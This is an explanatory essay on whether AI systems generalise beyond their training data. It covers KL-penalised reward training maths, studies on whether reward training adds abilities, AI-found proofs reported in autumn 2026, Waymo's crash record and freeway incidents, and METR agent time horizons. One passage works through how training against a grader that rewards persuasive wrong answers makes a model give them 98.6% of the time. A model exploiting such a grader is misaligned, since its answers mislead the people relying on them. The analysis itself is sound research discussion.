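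Zahavy is right that the measurements of the time didn't require replacing Newton's theory. But he also points out that the constant speed of light in the equations of electromagnetism contradicts Newton's absolute time, and that a model could find this contradiction by searching the literature. Newton's mechanics also predicts what would happen in the box, so no one needs to have felt weight to know it. The remaining step is to treat acceleration and gravity as the same thing. Einstein's account of how he took that step doesn't show that his way is the only one.

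### What training by reward changes

These arguments apply best to base models. Developers usually train them further by reward. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program or another model grades them, and training makes the better answers more probable. Many methods also subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. For a given prompt, let p(y) be the base model's probability of answer y, q(y) the new probability and r(y) the reward. Training then aims to maximise

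Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) log (q(y)/p(y)),

where the second sum is the KL divergence from the new model to the base model and β sets the size of the penalty. To find the best q, define

q*(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result turns the objective into

β log Z − β Σ q(y) log (q(y)/q*(y)).

The sum is again a KL divergence, so the objective is highest when q equals q*. The best model therefore multiplies each base probability by exp(r/β) and rescales.

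Suppose the base model gives the correct answer with probability 0.0001, this answer receives a reward of 1 and all others receive 0, and β is 0.1. Since exp(10) is about 22,026, the weight of the correct answer rises to about 2.2, while the other answers together keep a weight of about 1. The new probability of the correct answer is 2.2/3.2, or about 69%. The model now usually gives an answer that the base model gave once in 10,000 attempts, so its output no longer resembles the training distribution.

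An answer with probability zero stays at zero, however large the reward. Language models never give an answer a probability of exactly zero, but a tiny probability has almost the same effect. With the same reward and penalty, a probability of one in a billion rises only to about one in 45,000.

In practice the limit is tighter, because training can reward only the answers that the model produces. If the model makes 16 attempts at the problem above, the chance that any of them is correct is only 0.16%, so training usually has no correct answer to reinforce.

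Training on easier problems can help a model solve harder ones, because it uses the same parameters for both. Suppose a hard problem needs three steps, and the model gets each one right with probability 0.01. It will solve the problem once in a million attempts on average. If training on problems that need only one of these steps raises each probability to 0.5, the model will solve the hard problem once in eight attempts, and developers can then train on that problem too. In principle, reward training can progress in stages to answers that the base model would almost never give.

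### Does it add new abilities?

Researchers disagree about how often this happens. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with reward-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The reward-trained versions did better when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models did better when each had many attempts and needed only one success. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made existing solutions more likely without adding new ones.

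For example, suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5% of its attempts. After reward training, it solves one in 90% of its attempts and the other in only 0.01%. With one attempt per problem, average success rises from 5% to 45%. With 128 attempts per problem, the average chance of solving a problem at least once falls from almost 100% to about 51%.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) supports this view. It draws whole answers from a base model with probability proportional to p(y)^α, where p(y) is the model's probability of answer y and α is above 1. This favours likely answers, much as a low temperature does. Without further training, the method came close to the accuracy of reward training and sometimes exceeded it.

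By contrast, *ProRL* (2025), by researchers at Nvidia, reports that after much longer reward training on more varied tasks, a small model solved some problems that its base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model a set of invented operations on strings of letters, then rewarded it for combining two of them correctly. The model could then combine more than two, an ability that training on correct worked solutions did not produce.

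The findings are compatible if short training on familiar tasks mostly reinforces old solutions, while longer or better-chosen training builds new ones from known parts. Comparisons that allow many attempts also overstate the base model's ability when the answer is a single number, since the model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning. The mathematical results of 2026 don't settle the dispute, because outsiders can't compare the unreleased models that produced them with their base versions.

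### Searching with a checker

A model does not need to give the right answer often if a program can recognise it. At a probability of 0.0001, the chance that 10,000 independent attempts include at least one correct answer is

1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 63%.

The checker discards the rest. The model's distribution hasn't changed, but the user sees only the answer that passed.

Checking each step helps even more. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and the model has an even chance of getting each one right. A complete attempt succeeds about once in 10^30 tries. If a checker can identify the right step each time, the model needs only about 200 tries at single steps. Real proof checkers are less helpful. Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify, can check whether a step is valid but not whether it leads toward the theorem, which the model has to estimate.

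Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses an evaluator in a similar way. A language model proposes changes to a program, the evaluator scores the results, and the system builds on the best. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), mathematicians tried it on 67 problems in 2025, and it slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 and matched it on 36. One of the mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano, thought a specialist might have obtained any one of these results. The results of autumn 2026 were far harder.

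### Three results from autumn 2026

The first refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. Given n variables that can be true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", the task is to determine whether some choice of values satisfies them all. Trying every choice takes about 2^n steps. The hypothesis, which dates from 1999, was that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had found a faster algorithm. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by Fortnow on the blog he shares with Bill Gasarch, gives the main factor in its running time as

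2^(O(n log log n / √log n)).

Since log log n / √log n shrinks toward zero, the exponent eventually falls below cn for any c.

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later. An internal Claude model had found the core of the paper's algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. Both companies also produced Lean proofs. The discovery has no practical use so far. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every choice unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses.

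In early November, the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The Quantum Insider (2026) reports in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that the company's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson (2026), one of the two people who made the conjecture, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that human experts have since worked through and understood the proof.

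A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, was announced on 20 November. The hypothesis states that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line, and it implies that the primes are spread about as evenly as they could be. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the whole proof passed his checks, including one with an independently written checker. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed.

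This proof involved more human help than Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm did. By Alpöge's account, he decided to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and guided Claude to the analogous situation for the primes. Claude then took the work much further than he had, using areas of mathematics outside his expertise.

### What the models built on

All three results drew on earlier human work. Anthropic's 3-SAT paper cites 92 works, on subjects from satisfiability to the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had already reduced their question about quantum computers to a precise one about polynomials, namely whether every bounded, low-degree polynomial that varies appreciably must depend noticeably on at least one of its variables.

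The Riemann proof derives from Sergei Stepanov's argument for an analogous problem, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. AI had also made progress on the problem in the preceding months. In August, a Claude model raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%, and Anthropic acknowledged that the result owed much to decades of research. Before proving the full hypothesis, AI proved a weaker form, which Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) covers.

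Building on earlier results doesn't show that the models only copied, since human mathematicians do it too. Stepanov's argument uses a function that vanishes repeatedly at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to that. The new proof replaces the repetition with a long chain of theta lifts, which are existing constructions that nobody had used in this way. Claude proposed a chain of length √X for a sum over the numbers up to X, a suggestion that Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians.

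The models also contradicted their training texts. In October, an internal Anthropic model produced a proof that refuted two standard assumptions about how fast a computer can find three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and the shortest paths between all points in a network. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a text from two years earlier that calls both assumptions widely believed. A model that repeated opinions in proportion to how often they appeared in its data would have predicted that no algorithm could be faster than the assumptions allowed.

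OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in early October, but Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) notes that the company's AI had solved less than 10% of the problems it was given, so the famous problems AI solves may be only those that happen to lie close to known results. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is stronger evidence of new ideas because nobody picked the problem after the fact. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who points out that people had named it for decades as a sign of very advanced AI.

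Fortnow predicts that AI won't settle P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he writes that settling it needs new techniques that AI won't devise on its own, although he admits that he didn't foresee AI finding proofs at all. He adds in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that there are no good approaches to build on. A reader objected that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of research, and that people have often solved problems that once seemed hopeless. If AI settles the question, that will count heavily against Casado's view of concepts, but a failure will show little because people haven't settled it either.

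### Tasks without a reliable checker

Casado exempted domains with fixed rules, and mathematics is the clearest example, so the proofs don't refute his view as he stated it. But the exemption doesn't explain how the models succeeded. Lean's rules determine which steps are valid, but they allow an enormous number of them. With only two plausible choices per line, a proof of 76,000 lines would be one of about 10^22,900 candidates. No computer could search that many without a good way to predict which steps are promising, and the models' predictions remained good on theorems that nobody had proved before. "Structure" in Casado's first premise must therefore include much more than the frequencies of past proofs.

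However, people had stated all three problems exactly, including what would count as success. Einstein had to work out what a theory of gravity should explain. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, whose answers a program can check, and on open-ended ones.

The formula for reward training suggests that one cause is a grader that can't tell correct answers from persuasive wrong ones. If the correct answer in the earlier example has a base probability of 0.0001, a persuasive wrong answer has a base probability of 0.01, and both earn a reward of 1, training multiplies both probabilities by 22,026 before normalization. The model ends up giving the wrong answer 98.6% of the time and the correct one 1.0% of the time. More training against the same grader would not help. New concepts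 are often hard to grade for the same reason, since experts may disagree for decades about whether a concept is useful.

Physics lies between the two extremes, because measurements can check a theory once someone has proposed it. In November 1915, Einstein showed that his new theory accounted for the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. A program searching for theories could have used the same check. But matching one small number is a weak test, because many wrong theories could pass it with a suitable adjustment, as Newton's did when astronomers assumed an undiscovered planet.

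### Models trained only on old texts

Researchers can test Misra's claim by training a model on texts from before a discovery. AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* describes such an experiment by the researcher Michael Hla. He trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters on about 22 billion tokens from old books and newspapers, excluding references to relativity, quantum mechanics and other later physics. A model this small is a weak test of the limit because it could fail for lack of size or data. A success would need checking, because a misdated book or a leading question could supply the answer.

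Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, has proposed a similar test for artificial general intelligence. As The Free Press Journal (2026) reports in *'It's Soon'*, he would train a system only on what was known in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity. The choice of year determines which claim the test addresses:

| Training data end | Ideas the model would have to find |
|---|---|
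| Before 1905 | That time is not absolute, as in Misra's example |
| Early 1907 | That acceleration and gravity are equivalent, the "jump" in Zahavy's example |
| 1911 | That gravity is the curvature of spacetime, and the equations for it |

A model that passed Hassabis's test would have made one of the great discoveries in physics. But Einstein published the equivalence of acceleration and gravity in 1907, before the test's cut-off, so the model could have read about the step that Zahavy thinks no language model could take. An earlier cut-off would test whether a model could take that step itself, though it would leave less text to train on.

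Today's strongest models also get much of their skill from reinforcement learning, so a fair test would need to include it. The problems used in that training would need to come from the same period as the texts, or at least contain no later physics. Otherwise, the people who write the problems could pass on the concepts that the model is supposed to find.

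## Has the long tail held back self-driving cars and software agents?

Driving and most office work have no equivalent of the proof checkers used in mathematics. On The Cognitive Revolution in 2024, Casado used self-driving cars as his main example of how rare cases hold machines back. He expected rare cases to hold back software agents too, meaning language models that carry out a task over many steps. Two and a half years later, there is enough evidence to check both forecasts.

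### What Casado expected

Casado said companies had spent nearly $100 billion on self-driving over 20 years, yet its unit economics were still three times worse than Uber's. He granted that machines already drove better than people in many cases. The long tail remained, and he expected people to deal with it by changing the environment. He compared this to farming, where no machine can pick strawberries as cheaply as a person, but farmers can plant them in rows and add visual markers to help the machine. Cities could alter their streets in the same way.

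Labenz asked whether an assistant in 2027 could book a flight and a hotel from an invitation. Casado guessed that agents would get "80% there" and that this would be the easy part. He thought people would then redesign websites for the agents, with special signs and "lanes".

The help-desk chatbot described earlier shows why he distrusted high scores. If 85 of every 100 tickets are password resets, a chatbot that answers 90 tickets may be handling all the resets but only 5 of the other 15, a success rate of one third on everything else. The useful measure for cars and agents is therefore their success rate on uncommon cases.

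### Waymo's safety record

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 US metropolitan areas. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports about 357,000 rides a week in California in September 2026, half as many again as a year earlier. By the end of June, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of people:

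| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The human figures come from police reports and traffic counts in the same counties, weighted toward the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They cover all drivers, including drunk ones, and leave out freeways. Because about 32% of injury crashes never reach police records, Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

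The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, did its own study of about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the study found that Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, although its rate was higher in Austin.

A crash rate is a better measure than the chatbot's 90% because crashes are rare. By Waymo's figures, human drivers have an injury crash about once in 265,000 miles, so nearly all driving is routine and drops out of the comparison. But many human crashes happen in familiar situations, when a driver is tired, drunk or looking at a phone. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had about 404. A machine can achieve much of that reduction by always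 paying attention, even if it isn't good at handling unfamiliar situations.

The record also can't rule out very rare disasters. If a type of accident has not happened in 271.3 million miles, its true rate could still be as high as one in 90 million miles, at 95% confidence. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California alone in the third quarter of 2026. If it kept driving that much, an accident with that rate would happen there more than once a year on average. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

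### Closed lanes and school buses

Waymo's best-documented failures in 2026 occurred at freeway construction sites. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars that drove past ramp closure signs. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May and that its June recall report listed more than a dozen such incidents. Waymo resumed freeway rides at the end of July.

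The problem soon returned. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) lists eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another car briefly used the shoulder of Interstate 280 to try to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. It said the closed-lane incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

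On ordinary streets, a Waymo car followed a police officer's directions at an intersection but had a collision after something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A human driver would normally remember that the officer was still there. Waymo's cars have also repeatedly passed stopped school buses. In late 2025, Waymo updated its software to prevent this, but most of the violations that federal regulators are now investigating came after the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

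These failures support Casado in two ways. An incursion without a collision doesn't appear in the crash statistics, so a car can have an excellent crash record and still be unreliable in certain situations. Waymo's attempted fixes also didn't generalize well, since its cars kept entering closures and passing buses afterward.

But rarity is only part of the explanation. A school bus with flashing red lights is one of the most standardised sights on American roads, and road crews close freeway lanes all the time. Closures differ in how crews arrange the cones, signs and vehicles. But Waymo doesn't publish its training data, so outsiders can't tell how many closures the software had trained on or how closely they resembled the one at Burlingame. They therefore can't establish that these cases were out of distribution.

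Cars in a fleet can all make the same mistake, a tail risk that separate human drivers mostly lack. If each driver independently has a 1% chance of misreading a closure, the chance that three in a row misread it is one in a million. Three cars with the same software may all misread it for the same reason, as may have happened at Burlingame. Paoletto also mentions Waymo cars that stopped at intersections during a power outage, which puts every car in the area in the same unusual situation at once. Assuming that failures are independent is dangerous here for the same reason it was for banks in falling markets, as discussed earlier.

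### How the cars get through rare situations

Developers can prepare a car for a rare scene by simulating it. They train a generative model on recordings of driving, use it to generate what the car's cameras and other sensors would register in the new scene, and then train or test the driving software on the result. If the software can then handle real scenes that were missing from the recordings, it has generalised, although someone had to think of the scene first. The video models that Kang and colleagues tested did much better with new combinations than with new speeds. A generator is therefore probably more reliable for a closure with an unusual arrangement of cones and trucks, which is a new combination, than for a road with much less grip than any in the recordings, which is more like a new speed.

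Like the chatbot, Waymo's cars rely on people for cases they can't handle. Remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times in California in the third quarter, according to Hubbard. That is about four times per 100 rides, or once every 206 miles. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter. The figures don't distinguish common problems, such as a blocked driveway, from very unusual ones.

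A third method is to keep the car away from difficult cases. Waymo chooses its cities, maps their roads, and now operates where there is hardly any snow. Its temporary fix for closed freeway lanes is to keep its cars off freeways. This changes the distribution of situations the car encounters without making the software better at handling any of them.

Finally, a car that can't make sense of a situation can stop. This works even in situations nobody foresaw, because the car only has to recognise that something is wrong, not what it is. The cars that drove into construction zones evidently didn't recognise that. FourCastNet had the same weakness with Hurricane Lee. Stopping can also cause problems, as when cars block an intersection.

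Casado was therefore right that companies would work around the long tail as well as teach machines to handle it. But he expected the workaround to be redesigned streets, and Waymo's safety record comes from streets built for human drivers. Waymo's workaround is mostly to restrict where its cars go and pay people to help them.

It is less clear whether the economics have improved as much as the driving. Neither Waymo's safety data nor the California figures that Hubbard analyses include the cost of a ride. The California figures do show that 47.9% of miles were driven without a passenger, up from 41.1% a quarter earlier. Shapira had answered Casado that any cost disadvantage would be temporary, because the driver accounts for something like 60% of the cost of a ride. On that estimate, removing the driver from a $20 ride saves $12, so the company saves money overall if the sensors, maps, remote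 staff and any extra empty miles cost less than that. Shapira expected this to happen once a car could go many hundreds of miles without human intervention. One remote stop every 206 miles falls short of that, although a remote stop may be a smaller intervention than he had in mind.

The cost matters to an investor, but it is weak evidence of how well a car has learned to drive. A car that generalises well may need expensive sensors, and one that has only memorised a few bus routes could be cheap.

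### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then gives the same tasks to models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It estimates that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

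A simple model connects these figures to Casado's argument. Suppose that an agent fails whenever it meets an exception it can't handle, and that such exceptions turn up at a constant rate. Its chance of finishing a task of length t is then

2^(−t/h),

where h is the time horizon. A longer task is harder only because it contains more chances to meet an exception. With a horizon of one hour, the agent meets a fatal exception every 1.4 hours on average, and with a horizon of 27 hours, every 39 hours. On this reading, agents now get past most of the exceptions that stopped them in early 2025. People did the same tasks, so the progress did not depend on anyone making the tasks easier for machines. The model is only approximate, because real agents can also notice a mistake and correct it.

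The exact time horizons are uncertain. METR had few very long tasks early in the year and often had to guess how long they would take a person (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. The trend is more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*) included the uncertainty in human completion times when reanalysing the data, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error in those completion times as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

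OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed real research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026. Success also varied by type of task, from a high of 79% for monitoring training runs to a low of 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

These figures are much lower than METR's horizons suggest. By the formula above, an agent with a 27-hour horizon should finish a three-hour task 93% of the time. The comparison is rough, since the models and the standards for success may differ, but the gap is too large for task length to be the only thing that affects success.

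Casado's figure of 80% is hard to check because he didn't specify 80% of what. He was right that people would adapt software to agents. Since late 2024, many companies have adopted Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a standard way for models to connect to other programs, so that an agent doesn't have to click through pages designed for people. He also expected progress on the hard tasks to stall until people made such changes, but METR's results show rapid progress on tasks that take people a day or more.

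### Rare, long or hard to check?

If Casado is right about the cause, agents should fail more often on rare tasks than on common ones of the same length. In 2023, R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues tested something close to this by asking GPT-4 to decode messages in which every letter had been shifted by a fixed number of places in the alphabet. The procedure is the same for every message, and anyone can check the answer mechanically. GPT-4 succeeded 51% of the time when the decoded message was a likely sequence of words but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one, so rarity had a large effect of its own. The researchers later found that o1, an OpenAI model trained by reward to reason at length, did much better than GPT-4 but was still less accurate on unlikely messages than on likely ones.

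Other evidence suggests that progress depends on how easily answers can be checked. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to verify, because developers can't as easily use them for training by reward. METR's update included some tasks of this kind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

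Length and rarity don't easily explain the philosophy result. Scoring an argument presumably takes much less than 27 hours, and the internet is full of philosophical arguments and criticism of them. But philosophy lacks a mechanical way to tell whether a score is right. The failed test designs are harder to interpret, because designing a good test of AI is both uncommon and hard to grade. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

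OpenAI's results by task type don't settle the matter either. Agents completed only 25% of the tasks involving code that serves models. Such code can be tested, at least in part, by running it, so a lack of checking does not easily explain the low rate. Rarity might explain it, because a company's own serving software is unlike most public code. But such code may also have to meet stricter standards, or involve more parts of a large system at once. Monitoring a training run is more like the password reset, since most of the work is watching for a few familiar signs of trouble.
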